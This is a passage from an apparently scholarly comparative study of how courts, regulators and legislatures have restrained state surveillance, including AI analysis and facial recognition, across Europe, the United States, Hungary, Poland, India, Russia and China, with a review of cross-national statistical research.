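These safeguards apply only partly to AI analysis of data that an agency already holds. If GCHQ ran a language model over intercepted messages, it would need rules on selection, examination and use. But the Strasbourg court assumed that computers discard most traffic and that the interference becomes serious when a person reads the rest. A model can process every message and produce a ranking or summary, which an analyst may accept without opening any messages. The agency may not need selectors either. An officer could ask the model who seems to be organising a strike, and there would be no list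 of addresses to approve beforehand. A court could treat the officer's question as a kind of selector, but the Strasbourg court does not appear to have done so yet.

The judgment also concerns interception, so it offers little guidance on police files, purchased data or public records. In 2024 the British Parliament loosened the approval rules for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, partly to make it easier to train machine learning systems. Agency heads can authorise individual datasets within categories that a judicial commissioner has approved. The 2023 German ruling on police data analysis is broader than the interception judgment because it treats the analysis itself as a new intrusion, wherever the data came from.

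### Regulators: the Austrian decision

A data protection regulator can investigate without a lawsuit. Under the EU directive on police data, people may ask what the police hold about them. If the police refuse to answer, the regulator must check on the person's behalf.

In March 2023 police photographed a man at a climate protest in Vienna and later compared the picture with a database of more than 600,000 faces. The match led to a criminal investigation, which the authorities dropped. He learned about the face search only because he asked for his data. The digital rights group epicenter.works filed a complaint on his behalf, and the Austrian data protection authority found the search unlawful, according to the group's *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition* (July 2026).

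The police had relied on a clause written for managing fingerprint records. The authority held that the clause was too imprecise for facial recognition, which the directive treats as especially sensitive. It also held that the police's internal precautions did not count, because safeguards must be in the law itself. British judges, by contrast, had accepted safeguards that the London police wrote for their own cameras.

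The group argues that every face search the police have made since 2020 on this basis was unlawful. That follows from the authority's reasoning, although it was deciding only one man's complaint. The Austrian parliament could fix the defect with a new statute, restoring the power without narrowing it much. Still, one man's free request for his own data exposed a practice that the interior ministry had defended in answer to several parliamentary questions. Regulators have less power over intelligence services because EU data protection law does not cover national security.

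### The American privacy board

The United States has no general data protection regulator, but the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board covers counterterrorism. The board's 2014 report helped end the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records. Its five members can read classified files, and the board needs three of them for a quorum.

In January 2025 the White House told the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to resign. Two of them, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, did not resign by the two-day deadline, and the president dismissed them, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). In May Judge Reggie Walton held the dismissals unlawful and ordered their reinstatement. The D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended that order on 1 July, reasoning that the president can normally dismiss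 such officers at will and that the board's statute does not clearly say otherwise. The court later paused the appeal to await a Supreme Court case on the president's power to dismiss officials, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*.

Since then, the board has had one member, the Republican Beth Williams. In an interview published by Just Security, LeBlanc mentioned European doubts about whether Americans still protect Europeans' data adequately, because an EU agreement on data transfers relies partly on the board.

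In April 2026 PCLOB staff issued a favourable review of section 702, though no board with a quorum had voted on it (*Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026)). They found that 63% of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing in 2025 drew on section 702 surveillance. FBI searches for Americans in the data fell from 57,094 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025, after Congress required officers to get internal approval. The staff worried that some of the decline came from agents' fear of making mistakes. Over the last year, however, searches concerning politicians, journalists, religious groups and similar subjects rose from 227 to 839.

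Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology called the board's report on section 702 "a BethCLOB report", according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). His criticism concerns the board's independence more than its figures. The surveillance court and the Justice Department's inspector general had also found that the FBI's compliance had improved. The FBI has admitted that it previously made improper searches of section 702 data for information about people arrested during the 2020 racial justice protests and people involved in the Capitol riot.

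### The expiry of section 702

Congress renewed section 702 for two years in April 2024. An amendment requiring a warrant to search for Americans' messages failed in the House on a 212–212 tie. When section 702 came up for renewal again in April 2026, Congress passed short extensions. Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026) reported that the senators who lead the intelligence committee had agreed to press for publication of a classified court opinion of 17 March on the programme. The campaign group Demand Progress says that the opinion describes continuing violations and that the administration missed the senators' deadline. The opinion was apparently still secret in early December, so members have been debating renewal without a public account of the latest problems.

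In June President Trump named Bill Pulte, a housing official, as acting director of national intelligence (DNI). Democratic support for renewing Section 702 collapsed, and even the Republican Senate leader, John Thune, told reporters, "We don't need a weaponized DNI" (McDaniel (2026)). The law expired on 12 June. Surveillance continued because the law keeps existing court approvals in force until they run out, and the current one lasts until 17 March 2027.

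Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in the November elections and take over in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Jim Himes, who is in line to chair the House intelligence committee, wants to renew Section 702 before then and expects "a very different 702" if renewal waits. One plan is to attach it to the annual defence bill. Senator Ron Wyden opposes renewal without major reforms such as a warrant rule, and says he has never felt so close to getting them (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Congress had apparently not decided by early December.

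A warrant rule would make officers persuade a judge before reading an American's messages. One federal judge has held that the Constitution requires this. Opponents of the rule say that the delay could lead to deaths. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) points out that the rule would do nothing for the foreigners whom the programme targets. The German judgment of 2020, by contrast, protects people abroad.

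If Congress does nothing, the agencies will generally need an individual order for each target after March, and they could not realistically obtain 350,000 such orders. But in June the Republican chairs of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees asked the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order authorising the surveillance. It might then continue without a court approving it in advance.

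## When courts are captured, ignored or slow: Hungary, Poland, India and Russia

Governments in Germany, the United States and the United Kingdom often dislike surveillance rulings and write laws to limit their effect, but they generally comply. In Hungary, Poland, India and Russia, written constitutions let judges annul statutes, but that power did little to restrain surveillance. Hungary's governing party chose the constitutional judges, and Poland's parties disagreed about who the rightful judges were. India's courts took years to decide, and Russia ignored a ruling from the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg.

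### Hungary: the Pride ban of 2025

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, enough to elect constitutional judges and amend the constitution alone. It enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 judges to 15, and in 2013 it limited the court's review of constitutional amendments to questions of procedure. In 2011 it lowered the retirement age for judges to 62, which forced out senior judges, and the EU's Court of Justice found this unlawful a year later. In 2013 it lifted the age limit for constitutional judges so that five it preferred could stay, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary rushed constitutional changes undermine rule of law* (2026).

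On 17 March 2025 members of Hungary's governing parties introduced a bill to ban Pride marches, and parliament passed it the next day. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Legislative bullying of protesters* explains that if the government had introduced the bill itself, it would have had to publish it for consultation first. The law prohibits any assembly that displays content barred to minors under a 2021 "child protection" law, including depictions of homosexuality and gender reassignment. Participants risked fines of up to 500 euros, and organisers up to a year in prison. The president's office defended the law as protecting children from influences that harm their upbringing.

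The same law widened police use of automated face matching, which had been limited to crimes and petty offences punishable by custody. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *A gyülekezési joggal kapcsolatos jogszabály-módosítási javaslatok* (2026) explains that police could now use it for any petty offence, including attending a banned march. The tax authority would collect an unpaid fine after 30 days even if the person had appealed.

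In April 2025 Hungary's parliament amended the constitution by 140 votes to 21, giving children's right to development priority over every other right except the right to life. Judges could therefore no longer decide for themselves how to weigh freedom of assembly against child protection. The 2013 rule prevented the Constitutional Court from reviewing the amendment's content.

Organisers won three times in May and June 2025, when the Supreme Court, the Kúria, quashed police bans because the police had not established their facts, according to ILGA-Europe's *Hungary Assembly Act Timeline* (2026). Each time, the police could decide again. On 20 June the Kúria upheld a ban because the march would support transgender people's rights. It refused to test the law against the European Convention or refer it to the EU court, as the European Parliament's *Hungary's Pride ban* (2025) notes. In July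 it upheld a ban on a gathering to celebrate fundamental rights, after the police had objected to a transgender speaker and an openly gay organiser.

About 300,000 people marched through Budapest anyway on 28 June. ILGA-Europe's *Annual Review 2026 Hungary* (2026) reports that the police deployed many camera vans, and that Ákos Hadházy, an independent member of parliament, said they were using facial recognition. The police then announced that they would not fine participants. Without a fine to appeal against, the marchers had no easy way to bring the face matching before a judge. A year later its use "remains unchallenged", according to *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary* by ECNL, a legal advocacy group. ECNL also argues that the power probably breaches the EU AI Act's limits on live facial recognition.

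Prosecutors did charge organisers: Budapest's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, and Géza Buzás-Hábel, who organised the march in Pécs. In March 2026 both trial courts suspended the cases and asked the Constitutional Court whether the laws were valid. It does not seem to have answered before the charges ended. In April one of its panels turned away a separate complaint against the homosexuality clause in the 2021 law, on which the ban rests (Hungarian Constitutional Court's *IV/3135/2025* (2026)). The court had shown some independence in June 2025, when it told parliament to recognise foreign same-sex marriages as registered partnerships by the end of October, but parliament missed the deadline.

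Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 of 199 seats in the election of 12 April 2026. Nine days later the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the 2021 law violated EU law, including the Union's founding values (Wahl 2026, *Hungary*). Police approved that summer's march, and prosecutors dropped the mayor's case, citing the ruling (GCN, *Charges dropped against Budapest's Mayor for organising Pride*). The ban and the wider face-matching power were still law in June. On 13 October parliament voted by 139 to 51 to reform the 2021 law, and human rights advocates welcomed the change but saw decisive gaps (Bayer 2026, *Kurswechsel in Ungarn*). It is unclear whether the reform removed the face-matching power, which no court has narrowed.

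The new government has also remade the Constitutional Court. An amendment of July 2026 restored the court's full jurisdiction, let the judges elect their own president and brought back a retirement age of 70, which ended the terms of four judges. Human Rights Watch rightly sees a resemblance to the changes of 2011. Fidesz used retirement ages to tighten its hold on the courts, though, while this amendment also gives the court powers that a government would find inconvenient. But Tisza's two-thirds majority lets it choose the replacements alone.

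### Poland: spyware and a disputed tribunal

Poland's Constitutional Tribunal once reviewed surveillance laws much as Germany's court does. In July 2014 it found that no independent body controlled police access to phone records, and it gave parliament 18 months to fix this. The Law and Justice party (PiS) won power in October 2015, before the deadline. President Andrzej Duda, who came from PiS, refused to swear in three judges whom the outgoing parliament had validly elected, and the new majority filled their seats with its own choices.

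Parliament responded in January 2016 with a law that put police access to phone records on a fuller legal basis but did little to narrow it. Officers still needed no prior approval, and courts reviewed only summary reports every six months. The ombudsman, Adam Bodnar, asked the Tribunal to annul the new rules. He withdrew the case in 2018, objecting that people with no right to sit as judges would help decide it. A ruling from such a panel could have given the law legitimacy.

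In 2017 Poland's Central Anti-Corruption Bureau bought Pegasus, a program from the Israeli company NSO Group that takes over a phone. The money came from a justice ministry fund for victims of crime. In December 2021 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found traces of Pegasus on the phones of several government opponents, including Roman Giertych, a lawyer for opposition politicians, and Ewa Wrzosek, a prosecutor critical of the government. Senator Krzysztof Brejza's phone had been hacked 33 times in 2019, while he was running the opposition's election campaign. State television broadcast doctored versions of his text messages. PiS's leader, Jarosław Kaczyński, admitted that the state had bought Pegasus but denied that it had used it against the opposition.

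Polish law required a judge's approval for this kind of surveillance, and judges gave it, apparently without knowing which tool the services would use. Courts approve as many as 99% of wiretap requests, according to Klicki and Obem of the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish privacy group. Careful preparation by the agencies is a less convincing explanation for this high rate than it is in the United States, because Polish law did not require judges to confirm a reasonable suspicion (Notes from Poland's *Polish surveillance law violates human rights, rules European court* (2024)).

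Wojciech Klicki, one of the two writers, had complained to the European Court of Human Rights in 2017 with three other activists and a lawyer, Mikołaj Pietrzak. They argued that people in Poland who suspected surveillance had no way to have it reviewed. In May 2024 the court found three violations of the right to private life in *Judgment Pietrzak and Bychawska-Siniarska and Others v. Poland* (2024). The violations concerned covert surveillance by the police and other services, the retention of everyone's communications data, and surveillance under the Anti-Terrorism Act. The judgment came seven years after the complaint, after PiS had lost power.

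The new government took office in December 2023, with Bodnar as justice minister and prosecutor general. He reported that the services had used Pegasus against 578 people between 2017 and 2022. Parliament set up a committee of inquiry, which continued its work after the Tribunal held in September 2024 that parliament had created it unconstitutionally. By then the government had stopped publishing the Tribunal's rulings because, it said, some of the Tribunal's members were not lawful judges. PiS had also refused to publish a ruling in 2016. Zbigniew Ziobro, the former justice minister, refused to testify until police brought him before the committee in September 2025.

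Reform has been slower than the inquiries. Duda sent the new majority's bills on the Tribunal to the Tribunal for review. More than a year after the *Pietrzak* judgment, parliament had not rewritten the surveillance laws.

### India: a strong right and slow courts

India's Supreme Court has more power on paper than almost any other court. It can annul statutes, and even constitutional amendments that damage the constitution's "basic structure". Its senior judges also select new judges, and in 2015 the court struck down a law that would have given politicians a say in the selection.

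In August 2017 nine judges held unanimously, in *Puttaswamy v. Union of India*, that the constitution protects privacy as part of life and personal liberty. An intrusion needs a law, a legitimate aim and proportionate means. The question arose from a lawsuit over Aadhaar that K. S. Puttaswamy, a retired judge, filed in 2012. Aadhaar is a 12-digit identity number linked to a person's fingerprints, iris scans and photograph, and roughly 200 million people had one when he sued. The court issued interim orders limiting compulsory use of Aadhaar, but officials kept extending its use.

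By the final judgment in September 2018, more than 1.2 billion people had enrolled in Aadhaar. Four of the five judges upheld the system for welfare payments and tax, but barred banks and phone companies from demanding the number and cut the storage of authentication records from five years to six months. They also objected that a mid-ranking official could order disclosure for national security, and wanted a judge involved. Justice D. Y. Chandrachud would have struck down the whole act. Parliament responded in 2019 by letting banks and phone companies use Aadhaar again with the customer's consent. It also gave the power to order disclosure to a more senior official, still without requiring a judge.

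India's Supreme Court went less far in the case over Pegasus spyware. In July 2021 journalists reported that the phone numbers of Indian reporters, activists and opposition politicians were on a list of possible targets. The government would neither confirm nor deny using the spyware. In October the court said that national security did not give the state a "free pass", and appointed a technical committee under a retired judge. The committee examined 29 phones and found malware on five, but no conclusive proof that it was Pegasus. In August 2022, the day before he retired, Chief Justice N. V. Ramana said in open court that the government had not cooperated. The committee's report stayed sealed, and at a hearing in April 2025 the judges refused to release any part that touched on security.

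Police use of facial recognition has received even less scrutiny. Delhi's police obtained it to trace missing children and later used it on footage of protests and riots. In 2020 the home minister told parliament that software had used driving-licence and voter records to identify more than 1,100 people after riots in the capital. S. Q. Masood, an activist whom police in Hyderabad had stopped and photographed during a lockdown, challenged the technology in the Telangana High Court, which took up the case in January 2022. The case was apparently still pending in 2026.

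Cameras have meanwhile returned to protests in India. In July 2026, students gathered at Jantar Mantar, Delhi's traditional protest site, over a leaked medical entrance exam, and a command vehicle with cameras on a telescopic mast pulled up behind them (Singh and Chaudhary, *When State Watches Protest*, 2026). India has no statute on police facial recognition. Under the *Puttaswamy* test, the lack of a law alone should make the practice unlawful, but a court would have to rule that it is. The 2023 data protection act lets the government exempt government agencies from its requirements.

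### Russia: a judgment without effect

On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who faced prison for peaceful protests. Police found pictures of the trip on Telegram, a messaging service, and worked out Glukhin's name and address. A week later they arrested him at a station. He said officers told him that the underground's cameras had recognised him. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, about 283 euros, for failing to give notice of a one-man demonstration that used a "quickly (de)assembled object".

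Glukhin appealed, arguing that the police had used investigative powers meant only for crimes. Russia's Constitutional Court had limited those powers to criminal offences in 1998, but the Moscow City Court upheld the fine on the basis of the Police Act. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) also records that the number of cameras with live facial recognition in Moscow grew from about 3,000 in 2017 to 175,000 by September 2020.

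The Strasbourg judges had no official record that the police had matched Glukhin's face, and Russian law did not require one. They accepted his account because nothing else explained how quickly the police had identified him, and because the government had not denied it. They held that using intrusive technology to punish a harmless protest violated his rights to private life and free expression. The court required detailed rules and strong safeguards for facial recognition, especially for live use, but Cocito (2024), in *Glukhin v. Russia*, points out that it did not reject the technology as such.

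The European Court of Human Rights' July 2023 judgment changed nothing in Moscow. The Council of Europe had expelled Russia in March 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine. Russia remained answerable for events before 16 September 2022, but its government had stopped replying to the court, and a law of June 2022 barred officials from carrying out judgments that became final after 15 March 2022. Russia had been slow to comply even as a member. In 2015 the court condemned its system for intercepting phone calls, but the system stayed in place.

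The ruling did not deter Hungary either, although the country was still bound by the Convention. The judges had condemned Russia's use of face matching against people whose only offence was a peaceful protest. Less than two years later, Hungary's parliament passed a law allowing the same practice.

### What a court needs

Hungary and Germany rely on a two-thirds vote to keep one party from choosing the constitutional judges. The rule fails once a party holds two-thirds of the seats, as Fidesz did in 2010 with about 53% of the vote. An electoral system that seldom produces such majorities may therefore protect a court better than the appointment rule. In *The US Supreme Court Has Created the Conditions for Democratic Backsliding*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq told Gultasli that American appointments have always been political. Huq places more weight on federalism, since the states run elections.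 He also notes that the Supreme Court accepted in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss almost any executive official. That ruling probably weakens the case of the members the president removed from the American privacy board.

Judges can control their own appointments and still defer to the government, as in India. Its Supreme Court had no deadline for deciding cases. The chief justice decides which judges hear a case and when, so a difficult case can wait for years while the system it concerns becomes too large to undo. Governments can also interfere with the timetable. In December 2015 PiS passed a law making the Polish Tribunal hear cases in order of arrival, with at least 13 judges present, which would have delayed any challenge to the party's new statutes. Hungary's Kúria had neither problem and decided most of the Pride cases within days. Its quick rulings gave organisers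 clear answers before their marches but little protection.

Judges also need facts that only the government has. In *Glukhin* the Strasbourg court treated Russia's silence as a reason to believe the applicant, whereas in India the government's silence left the Pegasus question unresolved. The Strasbourg approach is easy to copy and removes the reward for refusing to cooperate, but a state that cannot disclose an operation may lose a case it deserved to win. The German method of judging a power by its wording avoids some of this problem, but it does not help against spyware that no statute mentions.

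Finally, officials must obey the courts. Courts have no police force of their own, and in Hungary and Poland some of the pressure to comply was financial. According to Wahl, about 10.4 billion euros of EU funds for Hungary were still blocked in May 2026, and the new government wanted them. But that pressure had not led Orbán to repeal the Pride ban. India and Russia face no comparable pressure from an outside court.

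### The same governments under other structures

A statutory charter would probably not have stopped Orbán. A majority that could amend the constitution within a month could have repealed or suspended an ordinary statute in a day, as the British Parliament suspended parts of the Human Rights Act for its Rwanda scheme. Parliamentary protection would have failed too, since members of parliament proposed the Pride ban and passed it overnight. India's parliament also failed to protect against surveillance. The government passed the Aadhaar Act as a money bill, which the upper house cannot block. In July 2021 a committee meeting on Pegasus collapsed for lack of a quorum after governing-party members refused to sign the attendance register.

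Poland's experience offers some support for entrenchment. PiS never had the votes to amend the constitution, so it had to fill court seats unlawfully and withhold judgments from publication. Because these breaches were open, the Strasbourg court and the EU had specific acts to condemn. Under a charter, the same government could have lawfully exempted its surveillance laws by simple majority.

But entrenchment also protects a captured court after the government that captured it has lost power. Poland's new majority cannot easily replace the Tribunal, which has ruled against the Pegasus inquiry. Hungary avoided this problem only because Tisza won two-thirds of the seats. About 35 areas of Hungarian policy require laws passed by a two-thirds majority, according to OSW, a Warsaw research institute, so a government with a narrow majority would have had to keep much of what Fidesz put in place.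 With a statutory charter, either country could have restored its old protections at the first sitting of parliament after the election.

A charter also spreads review across all the courts. A government can capture 15 constitutional judges in a few years, but replacing thousands of ordinary judges takes much longer. The two local courts that halted the Hungarian prosecutions are limited evidence of this. They could only refer their doubts about the statute to the Constitutional Court. A British judge can review an officer's conduct directly, but would still have had to apply a clear ban like Hungary's.

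Parliaments did some useful work where the government did not control every chamber. The opposition won Poland's Senate in 2019, and a Senate committee began investigating Pegasus in 2022, after the governing majority in the lower house refused to. The committee could not compel witnesses, but it heard victims in public and reported in September 2023 that the use of Pegasus had been unlawful. An inquiry with that power came only after voters changed the government. In Hungary, too, a new majority proposed five committees of inquiry into the Orbán years within weeks of taking office (ConstitutionNet's *Out of Illiberal Christian Democracy*).

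Voters thus achieved more than judges in both countries, which supports the view that rights ultimately depend on politics. But surveillance can extend to elections too. PiS won in 2019 after the Polish services had hacked the phone of the opposition's campaign manager and monitored it for months, and nobody can establish whether that affected the result.

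## What cross-national statistics show about rights, courts and surveillance

Courts' power to annul statutes did little to restrain surveillance in Hungary, Poland, India and Russia, but four countries are too few to show whether that is typical. Lawyers, economists and political scientists have compared many more countries but mostly studied rights in general. The few who measured surveillance did not compare constitutions.

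### Rights on paper

Two American law professors, Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg, have done the most extensive work. According to the blog Summary, Judgment, Versteeg read every national constitution in force in 1946 and every later change, recording more than a hundred kinds of rights provision. The data now cover 194 countries up to 2016. Chilton and Versteeg compare these texts with scores for what governments do. Most of the scores for civil and political rights come from the CIRI dataset, whose compilers read annual human rights reports and grade each country from 0 to 2.

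Chilton and Versteeg (2016), in *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?*, tested six political rights. They expected the rights to unionise and to form parties to work better than individual rights, because those two rights create organisations with the motive and means to defend them. In *Courts' Limited Ability to Protect Constitutional Rights* (2018), they tested nine rights. After controlling for other differences between countries, they found that governments treated unions, parties and religious groups better where the constitution protected them. They found no such link for free expression, freedom of movement, gender equality, education, healthcare or the ban on torture. Their 2020 book, *How Constitutional Rights Matter*, draws the same distinction between these two groups of rights.

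Privacy was not among the nine rights, and CIRI has no score for it. Chilton and Versteeg's theory predicts that it will be poorly protected, since it belongs to scattered individuals who often do not know that officials have violated it. But campaign groups brought or organised the lawsuits over German police software, London's cameras and the NSA's phone records, and telecoms companies also sued in the retention cases. Privacy therefore has organised defenders, but they depend on donors or commercial interests, whereas a union exists to exercise the right it defends.

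A three-point scale also misses most of what courts do about surveillance. If judges make the police show an identifiable danger before searching a database, thousands of people may benefit while the country's score stays the same. The finding that individual rights have no measurable effect is therefore weak evidence about such rules.

In *The Problem of Constitutional Rights Inflation*, Chilton and Versteeg (2025) argued that adding rights can do harm, because a government can use a right it likes as an excuse for ignoring another. Their evidence includes a survey experiment during a constitutional referendum in Chile and comparisons of countries before and after they added rights between 1946 and 2018. Hungary used one right against another in a similar way in 2025, when it gave children's development priority over freedom of assembly.

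### Whether courts make the rights work

In their 2018 essay, Chilton and Versteeg also tested whether a constitutional right is more effective where independent judges can enforce it. They counted a country as having such judges if it had judicial review and CIRI's top score for judicial independence. In their main models, none of the nine rights worked significantly better in those countries, and freedom of movement did significantly worse. Some alternative models showed a benefit for the rights concerning religion, torture or speech, but others did not.

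Countries with independent courts still respect rights more on the whole. Chilton and Versteeg did not find an extra benefit from writing the right into the constitution, which is roughly what distinguishes Germany from Australia.

*The Relevance of Law in Human Rights Protection* (Cross, 1999), an older study, came closer to surveillance by examining how well just over 50 countries protected homes from unreasonable searches, using a four-step rating from a published human rights guide. A constitutional clause on searches had no detectable effect (a coefficient of 0.02, not statistically significant). Judicial independence was associated with better protection (0.32, statistically significant), even after Cross allowed for wealth, war, democracy and Western culture. The coefficient for being a Western country was larger, at 0.48.

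Cross then split the sample by whether a country's constitution had a clause on searches. Judicial independence hardly mattered in the 34 countries with a clause (0.03) but mattered a great deal in the 20 without one (0.88). Cross suggested that independent judges protect the home whether or not the constitution mentions it, while a written clause may embolden even judges who are not independent. The Australian High Court's refusal in *Coco* to let police enter premises without clear statutory words fits the first suggestion.

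These figures are weak evidence, though. The 20 countries without a clause included England, Australia and France at one end and China, Iran and Nigeria at the other, so the contrast may reflect many differences besides their judges. Cross took the ratings for searches and for judicial independence from the same guide, whose compiler may have marked a country up or down on both at once. Cross also listed Mexico as having no clause, although Article 16 of its constitution has long required a judge's written order for a house search. In a group of 20, a few such errors could change the result. Searching a home in 1990 also differs from searching a police database.

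The evidence most directly relevant to weak and strong review comes from research by Versteeg, Yonatan Lupu and Pierre-Hugues Verdier, cited by Chilton and Versteeg, on how national courts enforce the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Courts had more success when they interpreted domestic statutes to fit the covenant than when they struck them down, apparently because interpretation avoids a public confrontation. British judges can use the same technique under section 3 of the Human Rights Act, though it is less effective when a statute's wording is explicit, as in Australia's AN0M law.

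Chilton and Versteeg give four reasons why courts achieve less than lawyers expect:

- Governments punish courts that obstruct them too often.
- Judges who foresee this avoid or postpone difficult cases.
- Judges rarely stray far from majority opinion.
- Courts are badly equipped to deal with some violations, such as torture.

The cases include examples of all four. India's judges let the Pegasus case stall, for instance, and secret surveillance resembles torture in that officials hold the evidence. Punishing courts does not always succeed, however. *Judicial Independence and Court Curbing* (Versteeg 2026) contrasts Poland, where the government largely succeeded in eroding judicial independence, with Israel, where the courts have so far pushed back.

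### Rules that keep judges independent

If judicial independence matters more than the wording of rights, the practical question is which rules produce it. Earlier studies disagreed on whether formal guarantees had any effect. In *Does De Jure Judicial Independence Really Matter?*, Melton and Ginsburg (2014) argued that researchers were wrong to test each guarantee separately. Using a larger dataset, they found that only the rules on selecting and removing judges were followed by more independence in practice, and that these rules worked in combination. Clauses that declare the judiciary independent or protect judges' pay are also common, but seem to add little by themselves.

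The effect was strongest in authoritarian states and where other institutions checked the executive. Formal rules matter less in established democracies, probably because customs there protect judges regardless of the written rules.

Hungary illustrates why rules on both selecting and removing judges matter, because a selection rule alone would not have stopped Fidesz from using retirement ages to remove judges. Germany still keeps the two-thirds requirement for electing constitutional judges in an ordinary statute, and Melton and Ginsburg's evidence suggests that this is one of the rules most worth entrenching. But their averages do not show how a particular court will behave, and India's Supreme Court, which selects its own judges, appears to be an exception.

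### Which countries have the tools

Steven Feldstein, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, published the first broad index of AI surveillance in 2019, covering 176 countries. He searched news reports, company announcements and other public sources for four types of system: facial recognition, "smart city" sensor networks, data-driven policing and automated monitoring of social media.

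*Global Struggle Over AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2022) counted 97 countries with at least one AI surveillance tool as of the 2022 update. V-Dem, a research project that grades political systems, classed 52 of them as democracies. At the time, V-Dem classed about 90 countries worldwide as democracies and about as many as autocracies, so nearly 60% of democracies had the tools, compared with roughly half of autocracies.

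Elections therefore do not keep governments from acquiring AI surveillance, though the figures are a poor guide to how governments use it. *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)* (Feldstein, 2022) does not separate legitimate from illegitimate uses. A country counts as having facial recognition whether it runs live face matching across a whole city, as in Moscow, or has one police force testing it on a single street. Democracies may also look worse than they are because their journalists and procurement offices publish more. Feldstein last updated the index in March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT, so it predates most police use of language models.

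### Unrest and facial recognition in China

The strongest evidence that these tools help a government control its population comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) draws 9,267 reports of protests, political demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 from a database of events extracted from news stories. It matches these to nearly three million government contracts, including 28,023 in which police and other security bodies bought from facial recognition firms. It then compares Chinese prefectures, administrative areas usually centred on a city, quarter by quarter.

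The first question was whether unrest leads to security purchases of facial recognition. A simple comparison allows for fixed differences between prefectures and for nationwide changes over time. It shows that when unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical spread), these purchases rose by 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, so officials seem to have been reacting to it.

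Something else, such as a local economic shock, might have caused both. To rule this out, the economists used the weather. When people are protesting somewhere in China, a thunderstorm affects whether a given prefecture also has a protest, but it should not affect police budgets in any other way. The economists used an algorithm to choose the combinations of 18 weather measures that best predicted unrest. Using only the unrest that weather predicted, they estimated an effect of 0.35 to 0.38. But the algorithm splits the data at random, and the median estimate across 100 splits was 0.24. The effect is probably real, but smaller than the headline figure and closer to the estimate from the simple comparison.

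The economists next tested whether the purchases reduce unrest. Officials buy more facial recognition where they expect trouble, so comparing protests in places with more and less of it would mislead. The economists instead used the weather as an outside shock and checked whether it produced less unrest in prefectures that had already bought more of the technology.

| What the prefecture had accumulated (one standard deviation more) | Change in the effect of protest-prone weather on unrest |
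|---|---|
| Facial recognition bought by security bodies | About a quarter smaller |
| Facial recognition together with high-resolution cameras | More than half smaller |
| High-resolution cameras alone | No effective reduction |
| Facial recognition bought by banks, hospitals, schools and other public bodies | No significant change |

The difference between the first and last rows matters most, because if local governments had fewer protests only because they were well run or modern, AI bought by hospitals should have shown the same pattern. Cameras also achieved little without software to identify the people on film, which supports the idea that linking data and drawing inferences from it do more for control than collecting it.

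The tools seem to have dampened surges in unrest, which is a narrower finding than a general reduction in protest. In quarters with average weather, prefectures with more facial recognition had almost the same amount of unrest as others, and those with more of both cameras and software had somewhat more. The estimate for facial recognition alone is only borderline significant in the basic model, though it is firmer when the model accounts for population. The weather was random, but prefectures chose how much to buy, so some unmeasured form of repression that came with the purchases could explain part of the result. Beraja and colleagues tested past unrest, police hiring and local leaders' career incentives, and none of these explained it.

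The data also omit important parts of the Chinese system. The main analysis excludes contracts signed by provincial and central authorities. In Xinjiang, where the state has watched the Uyghur minority especially closely, the provincial government signed almost 40% of the security contracts. Events that no news outlet reported are also missing. The economists warn against concluding that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

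A year after police departments bought facial recognition, they were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of new recruits worked at desks. This is a correlation, but it is what one would expect if the software concentrates power by letting a government control a city with fewer officers who might refuse an order. Firms that won contracts after unrest became three times as likely to start exporting, so repression in one country may help equip police in others.

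China has no independent courts that can annul surveillance statutes, so the study cannot show whether such courts would have changed the results. It does suggest why court rulings on facial recognition at protests matter, such as the Strasbourg court's in *Glukhin*.

### What a test of the three structures would need

None of these studies compares how entrenched judicial review, statutory charters and parliamentary protection affect surveillance. The matched comparison of data retention laws covers only five schemes, and EU law and a leak explain much of the variation.

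Simply adding surveillance to the existing country datasets would not work. Statutes and purchases are not good measures of use. Hamburg's police, for example, never used the data analysis power that Hesse's police used routinely. Secret programmes are missing until someone exposes them, so a researcher compiling a dataset in 2012 would have recorded no bulk collection of phone records in the United States. Countries also choose their constitutions. National statutory charters, for example, exist mostly in countries with British legal traditions, so it is hard to separate the charter's effect from the tradition's.

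A better dataset would have one row for each surveillance power in each jurisdiction. It would record the dates of first use, challenge, judgment and legislative response, and the result on the outcome scale. Two coders should grade each result separately, preferably from descriptions that do not name the country. The dataset would also need figures on use, such as faces scanned or records disclosed per 100,000 residents. Some of these figures already exist, including for London's cameras and Australia's retained communications data.

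A comparison limited to national surveillance powers would have too few cases. A researcher would need nearly 100 powers under each structure to distinguish, with the usual statistical confidence, one that narrows or stops 60% of powers from one that narrows or stops 40%. For parliamentary protection, the only national powers available are Australia's.

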